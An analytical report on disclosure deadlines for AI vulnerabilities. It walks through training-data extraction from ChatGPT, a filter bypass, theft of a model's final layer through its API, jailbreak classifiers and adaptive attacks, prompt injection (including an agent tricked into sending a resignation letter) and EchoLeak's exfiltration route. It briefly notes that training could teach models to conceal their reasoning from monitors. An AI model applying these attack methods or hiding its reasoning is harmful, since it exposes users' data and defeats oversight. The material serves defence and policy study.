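The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported in April 2026. The flaw let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free. The vendor told Anand that he was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. A staff member who handled such reports said that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand asked how many other people had found the flaw without reporting it.

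This is an anecdote about one flaw, which Anand chose because it was unusual, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Herr and colleagues' data, which ended in 2017, already included a vulnerability with 11 duplicate reports. A flaw that makes everything in a shop free may also be easier to notice than most.

Anand describes a failed embargo on a Linux kernel vulnerability. In late April, a team called Xint Code published a vulnerability named Copy Fail that it had found in a one-hour AI scan. A week later, researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another, Dirty Frag, after negotiating a five-day embargo with the companies and projects that distribute Linux. Other people had independently found the same class of vulnerability and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using it.

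It is unclear how much of this was due to AI, though the cause makes little difference to someone planning an embargo. The Decoder doesn't report how the other finders discovered Dirty Frag, and the publicity around Copy Fail may have led several people to look in similar places. Herr and colleagues warned in 2017 that one researcher's success can show others where to search.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents an economic model in which a vendor discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update, which also reveals the problem to a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown vulnerabilities. Otherwise the update may reveal something the hacker would not have found. So if AI makes searching easier, keeping a vulnerability secret protects users less.

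An attacker can also rediscover a vulnerability before the response window opens, while the maintainer still knows nothing about it. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's models, but the company had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports after such a review. Some of the others may be duplicates or problems that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says that limited capacity has delayed many reports.

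Anthropic could probably help measure how AI affects rediscovery. Its count of valid findings includes vulnerabilities that turned out to have been reported already, but Anthropic does not give a separate figure for them.

### From a yearly rate to a deadline

A yearly rate can be converted into a probability for a shorter window. If r is the chance that someone else finds a vulnerability within a year, and that chance is spread evenly over time, the probability of rediscovery within T days is:

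P(T) = 1 − (1 − r)^(T/365)

The table compares r = 15%, which is within the range Herr and colleagues found, with r = 80%. The higher rate is an assumption about what AI might do, and no study cited here measured it.

| Window | r = 15% a year | r = 80% a year (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 1% | about 12% |
| 60 days | about 3% | about 23% |
| 90 days | about 4% | about 33% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 avoids less than 3 percentage points of risk at the lower rate and about 20 at the higher rate. The larger reduction is the best argument for the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced, provided vendors can produce patches in that time.

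Real discoveries are spread less evenly. For Android, a constant yearly rate of 21.9% would give about 6% after 90 days, but Herr and colleagues observed 20.2% after three months. For Chrome, the same calculation gives about 3%, but they observed 9.5%. The calculation therefore understates the early risk for vulnerabilities like these. For RAND's collection, it overstates the risk, giving about 1.4% after 90 days compared with the 0.87% observed.

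Even a high rediscovery rate doesn't justify publishing a vulnerability that the vendor is about to fix. At r = 80%, about two thirds of vulnerabilities would still have no second finder on day 90, and some second finders would be honest researchers. Publishing every unfixed vulnerability that day would tell attackers about many they had not found. A firm deadline makes sense mainly because vendors fix more vulnerabilities before publication when they expect it. If vendors couldn't work any faster, a shorter deadline would expose more users to published attacks.

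### If no fix is coming

Finders usually delay publication to give the provider time to fix a flaw or make it harder to exploit. If the provider can do neither, that reason no longer applies, and a deadline can't speed up a repair. The finder then has to decide whether publication would help attackers more than it would help users protect themselves.

Suppose attackers who know about the flaw do harm D each day to users who have had no warning. Before publication, the expected daily harm is P(T) × D, where P(T) is now the chance that attackers have found the flaw by day T. After publication, all attackers know about it, but users can protect themselves and avoid a share s of the harm, so the daily harm becomes (1 − s) × D. Publication therefore reduces the expected daily harm once P(T) is greater than 1 − s.

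The next table shows when that happens under the constant-rate formula. Here r includes only finders who would misuse the flaw, and both rates are illustrative.

| Share of harm that warned users can avoid | Publish after, if r = 15% | Publish after, if r = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 237 days | 24 days |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 157 days |
| 10% | 14 years | 1.4 years |
| None | Never | Never |

For architectural flaws, a 90-day window would be right only by coincidence. Publication may be justified within weeks for a prompt injection that users can avoid by disconnecting their email. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, the finder should keep the working method secret indefinitely. When attackers already know the method, publication helps as soon as users can avoid any of the harm.

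The calculation probably favours publishing too early, because it assumes that one attacker does as much damage as all of them. A method that one group knows may become far more dangerous when thousands of people can copy it. The calculation also leaves out the option of warning people without revealing the method.

For AI models, the main difficulty is that r and s are both uncertain. The rediscovery studies by Herr and colleagues and by RAND cover ordinary software, so they don't measure how often two people find the same jailbreak. That rate could be much higher than the rate for software, since anyone can experiment with a chatbot and many jailbreaks combine techniques that are already public. It could be lower for a complicated method that took an expert weeks to develop.

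Researchers would first have to decide what counts as the same jailbreak. Two people may use the same trick in prompts that share hardly any words. A study that counted only identical prompts would find almost no rediscovery, while one that treated all role-play prompts as the same jailbreak would find it everywhere. A useful test would be whether one mitigation blocks both prompts.

These studies also don't measure how much harm attackers do during an embargo. A second report of a vulnerability shows that someone else knew about it, but not whether anyone used it against people. Providers of hosted models could check their conversation logs for such use and count later reports of the same method. If they published those figures, even as totals without prompts, finders would have a better basis for choosing a publication date.

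## What a provider can change within 90 days

The changes a provider can make to a hosted model range from blocking an account, which takes minutes, to training a new model, which takes months. The quick changes mostly stop one version of an attack, while the slower ones can sometimes remove the underlying weakness.

### Blocking accounts and text

The quickest response is to suspend the account behind an attack. This stops the attacker only until they open another account, and the method still works for everyone else, so suspension is useful mainly while staff prepare a better response.

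A provider can also block requests that contain a particular string or pattern. Staff can write such a filter quickly and apply it to every user at once. Attackers can often get past it by rewording the request, and a broad pattern blocks legitimate requests too. A rule against long stretches of repeated text, for example, might reject a badly formatted spreadsheet. OpenAI introduced a filter of roughly that kind after researchers found that repetition could make ChatGPT reveal its training data.

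### Training data from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, while working on an unrelated paper, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt was very repetitive. He and his colleagues didn't understand what they had found until 31 July, when they saw that long passages of the output also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of training text.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT had memorized parts of its training data. OpenAI had trained the model further to make it a helpful assistant (a step called alignment), and in ordinary tests it seemed to reveal almost none of that data. Having it repeat a word many times could make it stop responding like an assistant and produce text like that of an ordinary web page, some of it copied word for word. It then revealed training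 data about 150 times as often as in normal use.

To check that the text was copied, the team gathered nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments). For about $200 they recovered more than ten thousand training examples, and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as much data. One output contained a real email address and phone number.

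The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, 50 days after Nasr first saw the odd behaviour and 30 days after they understood it. They published 90 days later, on 28 November. Several other researchers had independently found the same behaviour in early August, and at least one had posted about it publicly, but none of them realized that the text came from the training data.

The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between patching an exploit and fixing the underlying vulnerability. The exploit is the particular attack, in this case the repetition. The vulnerability is that the model has memorized training data and that unusual input can make it stop behaving like an assistant. OpenAI could block the exploit by filtering repetitive prompts or by training ChatGPT to refuse them. Neither change would remove the memorized text, and a different prompt might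 still extract it.

The team compared this with a program that builds database commands from whatever its users type. A firewall can block any input that contains a known malicious command, but attackers can get the same result in other ways until someone changes how the program handles input. Programmers know how to make that change, but the team expected memorization in a language model to be much harder to understand and repair.

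Mark Breitenbach and Adrian Wood work at Dropbox, a file-storage company that uses OpenAI's models in its products. In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), they report that OpenAI's first filter caught only one kind of repetition. On 8 and 9 January 2024, Dropbox got past it with another kind and extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues had found no other production model on which their attack worked and had described it as specific to GPT-3.5.

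Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days but was blocking the new variant by 29 January, five days after the report. It let Dropbox publish on 19 March, after 55 days.

It is harder to say how long OpenAI took to introduce the first filter. Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that OpenAI introduced it after Nasr and colleagues published, and in another that it was already working by then. The earliest refusal they show is from 4 January 2024, 127 days after the original notice. Nasr and colleagues believed it was safe to publish on day 90, but they didn't say what OpenAI had changed.

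Attackers can also reach the memorized text without repetition. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo alignment and recover thousands of training examples from proprietary models.

### Changing the interface

A provider can also restrict a feature that an attack depends on. OpenAI and Google both did this after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed how to copy one layer of a model through its public API (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

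A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. It computes the scores in its final layer:

scores = W × g(prompt)

Here g(prompt) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model produces, and W is a table of weights with one row for each token and h columns. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA models, in which h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each prompt produces 32,000 scores, but they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete lists of scores can work out h, which is a clue to the model's size. They can also recover W, except for a change of coordinates that the outputs can't reveal.

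Providers didn't show users the full lists of scores. But some APIs reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let programmers make chosen tokens more or less likely, a setting called logit bias. An attacker could combine the two features to reconstruct the scores.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension (h) of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They then deleted the data. A long embargo put few people at risk because one layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it.

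The researchers had known about the basic method since 2020 but didn't realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They tested it in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several that weren't, in case a variant worked there. They wrote in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that Google changed its service "after a standard 90-day disclosure period" and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. If those details are exact, the notices went out between 1 and 4 December and both companies acted 90 to 93 days later. The researchers published later in March.

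Both changes came around day 90, which suggests that the companies worked to the deadline, as the vendor sometimes does in the model by Arora, Telang and Xu. They may not have needed all that time. The companies were also unusually well placed to respond, because most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI.

Carlini and colleagues compared several possible defences, and nearly all of them would take something away from honest customers.

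| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Breaks legitimate uses, such as keeping output to a required format |
| Offer only a list of forbidden tokens | Prevents it | Keeps some of those uses |
| Forbid logit bias and probabilities in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers lose the combination |
| Add noise to the scores | Prevents it if there is enough noise | Can make the model less useful |
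| Limit logit-bias requests for each prompt | Can prevent it | Requires records of all users' requests, which is a privacy risk |
| Split the final layer in two | Prevents it | Makes the model less efficient |

OpenAI and Google restricted the use of logit bias together with token probabilities. The attack is still possible but considerably more expensive, and the paper already included slower versions that don't need probabilities. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

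The attack relies on the shape of the final layer, which is common to many language models, so the weakness is architectural. Changing the interface was still a reasonable response, because outsiders can reach the layer only through the interface and the information they could steal was not very valuable. Publication was also hard to avoid for long, because Carlini and colleagues note that Finlayson and colleagues had discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time.

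An interface change can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful prompt injection. ChatGPT used to display images from any website, so an injected instruction could make it put private data in an image's address, and loading the image sent that data to the attacker. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, reported that OpenAI had added a check on whether each image was safe to load. Blocking all outside images would have been more thorough, but ChatGPT would have lost a useful feature. The problem had existed for a long time before OpenAI acted, so providers may not make even simple changes quickly.

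### Adding or retraining a classifier

A safety classifier can check the model's answer as well as the user's request, and it can detect a jailbreak whose wording matches no string filter. The provider can also retrain the classifier without changing the main model, so this is the usual response to an urgent jailbreak.

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report on Fable 5 is the example with the clearest dates. Anthropic says that it, government agencies and outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a way around them. According to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, Anthropic first sent certain risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap. It then trained the new classifier, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing unit,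 evaluated both the old and new safeguards.

All this happened in the 18 days before the government lifted its controls. Anthropic couldn't sell its newest models until it satisfied the government, so few finders can expect a provider to act as quickly.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic accepts that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the classifier still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, so false alarms are less disruptive.

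### Rapid response from a few examples

A classifier trained on one reported prompt might learn to recognize only that prompt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a provider could use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Peng and colleagues chose six known jailbreak strategies, such as disguising a request in code or leading up to it gradually over a conversation. For each strategy, they gave the defence one or more successful examples. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar prompts on other harmful subjects, and the defence learned from those as well. They tested the defence on new attacks that used the same strategy and on altered versions it had never seen. They also measured how often it refused harmless questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

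They compared five defences on three models, including GPT-4o. The most effective was retraining a small classifier that screened each request. After being trained on one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and that of altered versions by 93.6%. Automatically written text patterns also worked well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones, the same weakness Dropbox found in OpenAI's filter.

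Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly with the retrained classifier. The measured increase may be a little too low, because the training included harmless questions from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection.

A 93.6% reduction is large but doesn't stop a patient attacker. If an altered attack worked half the time before, it would now work about 3% of the time, so an attacker would need about 30 independent attempts on average. A provider that watches for repeated failures could suspend the account before then, in which case account suspension, though crude, and a classifier work better together than either does alone.

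The method also requires someone to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can identify harmful answers after the model has given them. A finder's report supplies that first example, which is a good reason to include several working prompts where possible. The results also support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view of such defences, at least if attackers don't study the defence and redesign their attacks around it.

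### Newer classifiers and what they cost

Anthropic's classifiers show how much a provider can improve this kind of defence and how long a new design may take. The company trains them on artificial examples written to follow a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

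Those classifiers checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by scattering a dangerous request through harmless text or by getting the answer in coded language. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question, because an answer that seems innocent alone may be plainly dangerous when read with the question. To save money, they later put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges.

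Paid participants looked for universal jailbreaks in each version. They had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as a model without safeguards would.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
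|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap classifier first, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer systems had about half the rate of the old one, but the counts of two and five vulnerabilities are small, so chance could explain part of the difference. The test of the two-stage system also used different questions and rewards.

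The final version of Anthropic's classifier system adds a detector that monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text. It needs about one fortieth of the computing power of the first exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported for the first generation. Trials like this take time, but they let a provider find out, before blocking anyone, how many honest users a new classifier would obstruct.

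The results depend heavily on who is attacking. No paid participant had found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all the questions in full, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

### When attackers adapt

A provider usually tests a repair against attacks it already knows about. After the repair, attackers can study the model's new behaviour and adjust their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks designed this way bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

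A provider that tests a safeguard only against plain harmful requests can greatly overestimate how well it works. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) tested a safeguard made up of extra instructions telling the model to refuse harmful requests. With the safeguard in place, plain harmful requests succeeded 3% of the time, while an attacker who searched for fluent, persuasive wording succeeded 75% of the time.

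Attackers sometimes get worse answers when they get past a filter, because the coded language they need can confuse the model. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. They warned that better attacks would probably preserve more of the model's ability. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported an attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, while reducing the model's capabilities by less than 5%.

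Classifiers are still useful, because a defence that forces attackers to spend 100 hours instead of one keeps many of them out. But a provider that has blocked a reported jailbreak may still be vulnerable to the next variant, and the finder is often the person best able to look for one. If the provider has a repair ready by day 30, the finder can spend part of the remaining window trying to break it. Dropbox found the gap in OpenAI's filter within six weeks after Nasr and colleagues published their paper. Someone testing the filter during the embargo might have found the gap before attackers could learn from the paper.

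### Further training and new models

A provider can also train the model itself to resist an attack. This protection works even where no classifier is running, and it can cover many wordings of the same attack. But the model keeps its dangerous knowledge and may start refusing harmless requests that resemble the attack. Any retraining can change behaviour that customers rely on, so staff have to test the new version on ordinary work as well.

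Alignment can also hide a flaw from testers. Before Nasr and colleagues found their attack, GPT-3.5 appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model, though it had memorized a great deal. They recommended testing both the base model (the version before alignment) and the finished product, because neither test alone shows whether a safeguard has removed a weakness or only hidden it.

Training against a symptom can make other safety work harder too. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a provider trained a model never to mention dangerous subjects in that reasoning, the model might learn to conceal its reasoning, which would make misbehaviour harder to detect.

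Published cases reveal little about how long further training takes. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Breitenbach and Wood report that OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in response to the extraction attacks. A provider could probably make a small adjustment within 90 days, but a broad change to the model's behaviour would leave less time for testing.

Training a new model from scratch gives the provider the most freedom, since it can change the data, the training method and the architecture. It also takes the longest, and the old model stays vulnerable until the provider withdraws it. A new model is unlikely to be ready within 90 days unless it is already nearly finished.

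A successor model may still have the flaw. Nasr and colleagues found that larger models generally revealed more training data. In the RedPajama family, 0.77% of the output of a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was memorized text, compared with 1.44% for one with 7 billion. Removing duplicate passages before training didn't help in their comparison. The larger Pythia model produced 0.55% memorized text when trained on the ordinary data and 0.60% when trained on the deduplicated data. That is only one family of models, and there may be better ways to clean the data, but a provider couldn't safely promise that its next model would solve the problem.

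### Redesigning the product

Sometimes the flaw is in the service around the model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes one at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies hide their models' reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. To avoid storing the reasoning, they encrypt it and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The companies hadn't tied the encrypted text to a particular customer or conversation, so outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning, including from sessions that other people had shared online.

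Extensive training against revealing their reasoning didn't protect the strongest models, because the flaw lay in how the service handled the encrypted text. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 pieces of personal information from files that developers had posted publicly, though some of the personal information belonged to invented people in software tests.

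A researcher named Green reported the basic problem in May 2026 but says the companies didn't acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and sent the companies a full report, which all of them acknowledged. The attacks then stopped working, and the paper appeared in August. The change therefore came within about two months of the tests, but took longer counting from Green's report. The companies probably found a demonstration that exposed passwords harder to dismiss than a report about interchangeable text.

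Panfilov and colleagues don't know exactly what the companies changed. They suggest keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers, which would remove the flaw but require more storage and a more complicated API. A less demanding alternative is to tie each encrypted block to one user and conversation. Tying it to one model as well would make it harder for customers to switch models mid-conversation.

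They call the flaw architectural, and it did follow from a design decision. But each company controlled its own service and could change it without inventing a new kind of language model. Apple was in a similar position with the task_t flaw, which also required a company to redesign its own code.

Even a provider that controls the design may not control every route to its models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported in September that the extraction still worked through one reseller of access to the models. The researchers had told both the providers and the reseller before submitting their paper. A finder who publishes as soon as the provider's website is safe could expose customers who reach the same model through another company.

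### Which flaws fit the window

The dated cases suggest that 90 days is generous for many model flaws, provided the aim is to stop the reported attack.

| Case | Change | Time from notice to change |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox's variant of the ChatGPT extraction | Wider text filter | 5 days |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | New classifier | At most 18 days from the government's order |
| Hidden reasoning | Not disclosed | Less than about two months from the tests |
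| Model stealing | Restricted interface | 90 to 93 days, if the team's account is exact |
| Original ChatGPT extraction | First text filter | Unknown, but at most 127 days |

Researchers or journalists chose to write about these cases, and all of them involve large companies. A jailbreak report that nobody opens won't lead to a classifier, however long the researcher waits. The cases still show what a provider can do once it takes a report seriously.

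Thirty days should usually be enough to address a jailbreak of a hosted model if a filter or classifier can recognize the attack. The provider can respond within days, then use the remaining time to check variants and measure how many harmless requests it is blocking. If the jailbreak exposes a weakness in the classifier's design, as the coded answers did with Anthropic's first-generation classifier, 30 days may allow only a temporary block. The papers on the first and second generations appeared a year apart, though publication dates don't show when Anthropic deployed each improvement.

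A 90-day window suits interface flaws better than a 30-day one if customers' software depends on the affected feature. Those customers need warning before the provider removes it, because removing it suddenly may break products that have nothing to do with the attack. If the feature is little used, or attackers can already use it to steal private data, the provider should restrict it immediately and deal with complaints afterwards.

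A company can also fix a flaw in its own product design within 90 days, as the hidden reasoning case suggests, but the finder should ask about resellers before agreeing on a date.

Ninety days is too short to fix a model's memorization of training data. In that time OpenAI could block one way of extracting the data, but the data remained in the model and other methods could still extract it. A finder who reports a flaw like this should plan to publish while the vulnerability still exists, and use the 90 days to get the best available mitigation in place.

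## Why some flaws cannot be fixed within the window

Prompt injection, like the memorization of training data, will probably outlast any response window. A provider can block the injections it knows about, but its model will still sometimes follow instructions in the text it reads. Prompt injection can harm users more than memorized text can, because companies now connect their models to people's email, files and household devices.

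### One sequence of tokens

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize the day's email. The company that built the assistant has written standing instructions for it. Its software joins those instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long text. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, so the model receives a single list:

t₁, t₂, t₃, …, tₙ

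The first few hundred tokens might be the company's instructions and the last thousand a stranger's email, but they all go through the same calculations. From the whole list, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The assistant uses tools the same way. To send a message, the model produces tokens that the surrounding software recognizes as a command. The words in the stranger's email and in the user's request both affect the probability of that command.

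Developers try to keep the parts separate by inserting markers where each part begins and training the model to prioritize the company's instructions over anything in a document. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns how much weight to give them only from examples.

In this training, the developer gives the model many documents with planted instructions and rewards it for ignoring them. Each round adjusts the weights to improve the model's average performance on these examples. A good average doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions planted in an email worded unlike any of the examples, and attackers can write as many such emails as they like. If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers who learn from their failures can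 do better, as the research on adaptive attacks found.

### Why the database remedy doesn't work here

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites that build database commands (written in SQL) from whatever visitors type.

Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command with a blank in it:

SELECT address FROM customers WHERE name = ?

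The database interprets the command without using the visitor's text, then treats that text only as a name to search for, even if it is valid SQL. This protection holds for every possible input, so repeated attempts don't help an attacker.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this his main point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025). Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can highlight the data or train the model to put instructions first, but both methods add a distinction that the technology doesn't make itself. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases.

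Another obstacle is that users want an assistant to act on what it reads. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but if a user has asked an assistant to keep the calendar up to date and a colleague emails that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the assistant should update the calendar. A rule that nothing in an email may influence an action would stop the attack, but it would also stop much of the assistant's useful work.

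### Can anyone eliminate it?

David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He advises organisations to manage it as a lasting risk, and to consider whether a language model is the right tool if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He worries that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer defaults became common.

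OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which discusses the Atlas browser's agent, a tool that can click and type on websites for the user. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection for years and says that the problem, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The comparison is reasonable but may understate the problem, because a scammer usually has to fool people one at a time, while an injection that works on one copy of an agent has a good chance of working on all the others.

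OpenAI thinks it can make attacks harder and more expensive. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it, and the attacking model uses the resulting record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the draft. This repeats several times. OpenAI expects the attacking model to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning.

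In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks its system had discovered and released it to all Atlas users. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the agent became.

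Some security researchers call prompt injection unfixable, though nobody has proved that a language model can't separate instructions from data. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that blocking one prompt creates an illusion of security, because another will surface, often on the same day. That is a fair description of single prompts. The evidence that the flaw itself can't be fixed is a good explanation of why the separation is hard and a long record of failed defences. In 2025 Adir Gruss, co-founder of the company Aim Security, pointed to active research on models that separate instructions from data more reliably.

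Whether a complete fix is impossible or only unknown hardly matters when choosing a publication date, because it won't arrive within 90 days either way. The word "impossible" is more misleading when people apply it to whole products. A company can't promise that its model will ignore every malicious email, but it can build an assistant that has no way to forward private messages to strangers.

### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

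David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can normally fix the flaw, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He therefore recommends surrounding the model with ordinary software that restricts what it can do, whatever text it receives.

An online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista produced a simple rule. When a model processes text from someone, the system should reduce the model's privileges to those of that person. A stranger has no right to delete a user's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to delete them either.

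Willison (2025) has a related test for data theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is at risk if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker completely, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. The resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, for example, could have harmed the user even though no data was stolen.

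IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, knows of no way to make an AI system itself keep confidential information strictly apart from everything else. It therefore advises organisations, at least for now, to use separate AI systems for sensitive and other information.

A more ambitious design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. David C counts their paper among the first major publications on dealing with prompt injection through design. CaMeL uses two models and ordinary software to handle a request such as "Send the sales report to the address in Anna's last email."

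1. The first model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds Anna's last email, extracts an address from it and sends the report there.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send anything.
3. The ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before the report goes out, it checks the address against a rule, for example that sales reports may go only to people inside the company.

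An instruction hidden in Anna's email can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. It could still make the second model return a false address. Protection then depends on the rule, and if the rule allows reports to go to anyone, the attacker gets the report.

The design gives up some usefulness in exchange. It suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start but has trouble with "read this email and do whatever it asks", because nobody can plan those steps in advance. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the rules are too strict, the assistant keeps refusing or asking for permission. A user who gets twenty such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

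Adding a design like this to an existing product is a large job. The company has to decide which actions need rules, rebuild the connections to email and files, and accept that some features will stop working. It could plausibly restrict one dangerous feature within 90 days, but rebuilding a whole assistant would probably take longer.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft's response to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, gives some idea of how long even the smaller job can take. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. An attacker could email an employee and wait for the employee to ask Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot might then retrieve the attacker's email together with confidential files, follow the instructions in the email and send data to the attacker, all without the employee clicking on anything.

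*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past three of Microsoft's safeguards in Copilot. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the attacker's email, which read like a normal business request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The chat window loaded images automatically, so data could leave in an image's address without a click, as it once could from ChatGPT. To prevent this, Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Teams service that would fetch addresses on other domains.

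Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months studying Copilot, and found the vulnerability and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed repair to May. Aim published on 11 June. Depending on the exact days, Microsoft finished the repair 90 to 150 days after the report, and Aim published 131 to 161 days after it.

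Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was on the very high side. He attributed part of the delay to involving the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of vulnerability to them. So at least some of those months went into organising the work, and a second report of the same kind should go faster, at least at Microsoft.

As far as Reddy and Gujral could tell, Microsoft changed the product around the model. Copilot now strips images and the overlooked style of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft labeled the vulnerability CVE-2025-32711 and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it.

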